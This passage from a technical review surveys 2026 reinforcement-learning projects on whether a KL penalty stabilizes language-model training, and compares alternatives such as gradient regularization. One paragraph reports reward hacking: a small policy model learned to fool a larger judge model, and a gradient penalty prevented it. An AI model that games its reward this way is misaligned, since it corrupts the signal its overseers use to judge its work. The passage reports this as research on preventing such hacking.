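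For *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with responses of up to 65,536 tokens and 64 tool calls. Runs often collapsed after 300 steps. According to Lambert, who worked on the project, a small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. The team instead stabilized training with more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, larger groups and a more reliable system for running the tasks. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1.

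Two other 2026 projects found that training failed without the penalty. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model from its pretrained base, without human-written reasoning examples. They used k3 as a loss with β = 0.0001 and reset the reference every 400 steps. They also trained a 104-billion-parameter model with and without the penalty. Without it, the gap between the probabilities computed by the training code and by the text generator kept growing, the entropy collapsed, and the reward eventually crashed. All these measures stayed stable in the run with the penalty.

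This effect is surprisingly large for such a small coefficient. On a token the policy overuses, the k3 penalty's coefficient can't exceed 0.0001, while group-normalized advantages are usually around 1. But a weak pull in a constant direction can add up over many steps, particularly on tokens that don't affect whether the answer is correct, where the reward signal averages out. The penalty may also have mattered more for this training method than for most. The method amplifies updates to rare tokens so that the base model learns to reason faster, and Tang and colleagues found that this made it more prone to entropy collapse than GRPO or DAPO.

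Even that run used the KL penalty only in its first stage. The researchers then distilled the model's best reasoning into a fresh copy of the base model and continued training without the penalty, arguing that it would restrict exploration. Accuracy on the AIME 2026 problems rose from 88.1% to 92.5% during this second stage. Because the researchers also changed how the loss averaged over tokens, the gain can't be attributed to removing the penalty alone, but removing it at that point did not cause a collapse.

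*ReToolSQL* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. Without a penalty, the entropy of a Gemma 4 model learning to write database queries fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, after which accuracy stopped improving. With β = 0.005 for 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero afterward, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept rising. The comparison doesn't include a constant β, so it supports an early penalty but doesn't show that the decay was necessary.

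In both these failures and the asynchronous runs that collapsed without a penalty, the penalty helped by keeping training stable and preserving variety. A correct reward didn't eliminate instability or loss of variety. More precise arithmetic, better importance weights or a different clipping rule can address some of the same instabilities, which may be why recipes with those features work without the penalty.

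### Learned reward models

The evidence against the penalty comes mostly from program-checked rewards, and Lambert links the shift in practice to them.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared the KL penalty with alternatives. The training runs used Dr. GRPO with a single update per batch. The tasks included summarization with a learned reward model, mathematics with a rule-based reward, and mathematics with another language model as the judge.

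One alternative to the KL penalty adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the reward's gradient. The idea is that a reward model's mistakes often form narrow peaks, where a small change in the policy changes the score sharply. Penalizing large gradients steers training toward flatter regions, where the scores are more likely to be right. Computing this penalty requires the gradient at a second, slightly shifted set of parameters, so each update takes more computation.

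On the summarization task, a GPT judge preferred summaries from this method to those from training with a KL penalty. Regularly resetting the reference also led to flatter regions and better results. In the judge experiment, a model with half a billion parameters learned to fool a judge three times its size, even though the judge was given the true answer. The gradient grew sharply as this happened, and the new penalty prevented it.

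The result casts doubt on the KL penalty for the task it was meant for, but the supporting theory is incomplete. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, while a language model picks discrete tokens. It also doesn't rule out a reward model that is wrong over a broad, flat region. The experiments compare the KL penalty with other forms of regularization, but they don't compare k1 in the reward with k2 or k3 as a loss. For a learned reward, the choice of estimator therefore still depends on the derivations, which favor the reverse KL because its pull on an overused token keeps growing.

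Even with a correct gradient, the KL penalty does not fix the reward model's mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues against relying on the penalty because the optimizer still maximizes the same flawed score within the smaller set of policies that a KL constraint allows. The paper proposes correcting the reward signal instead.
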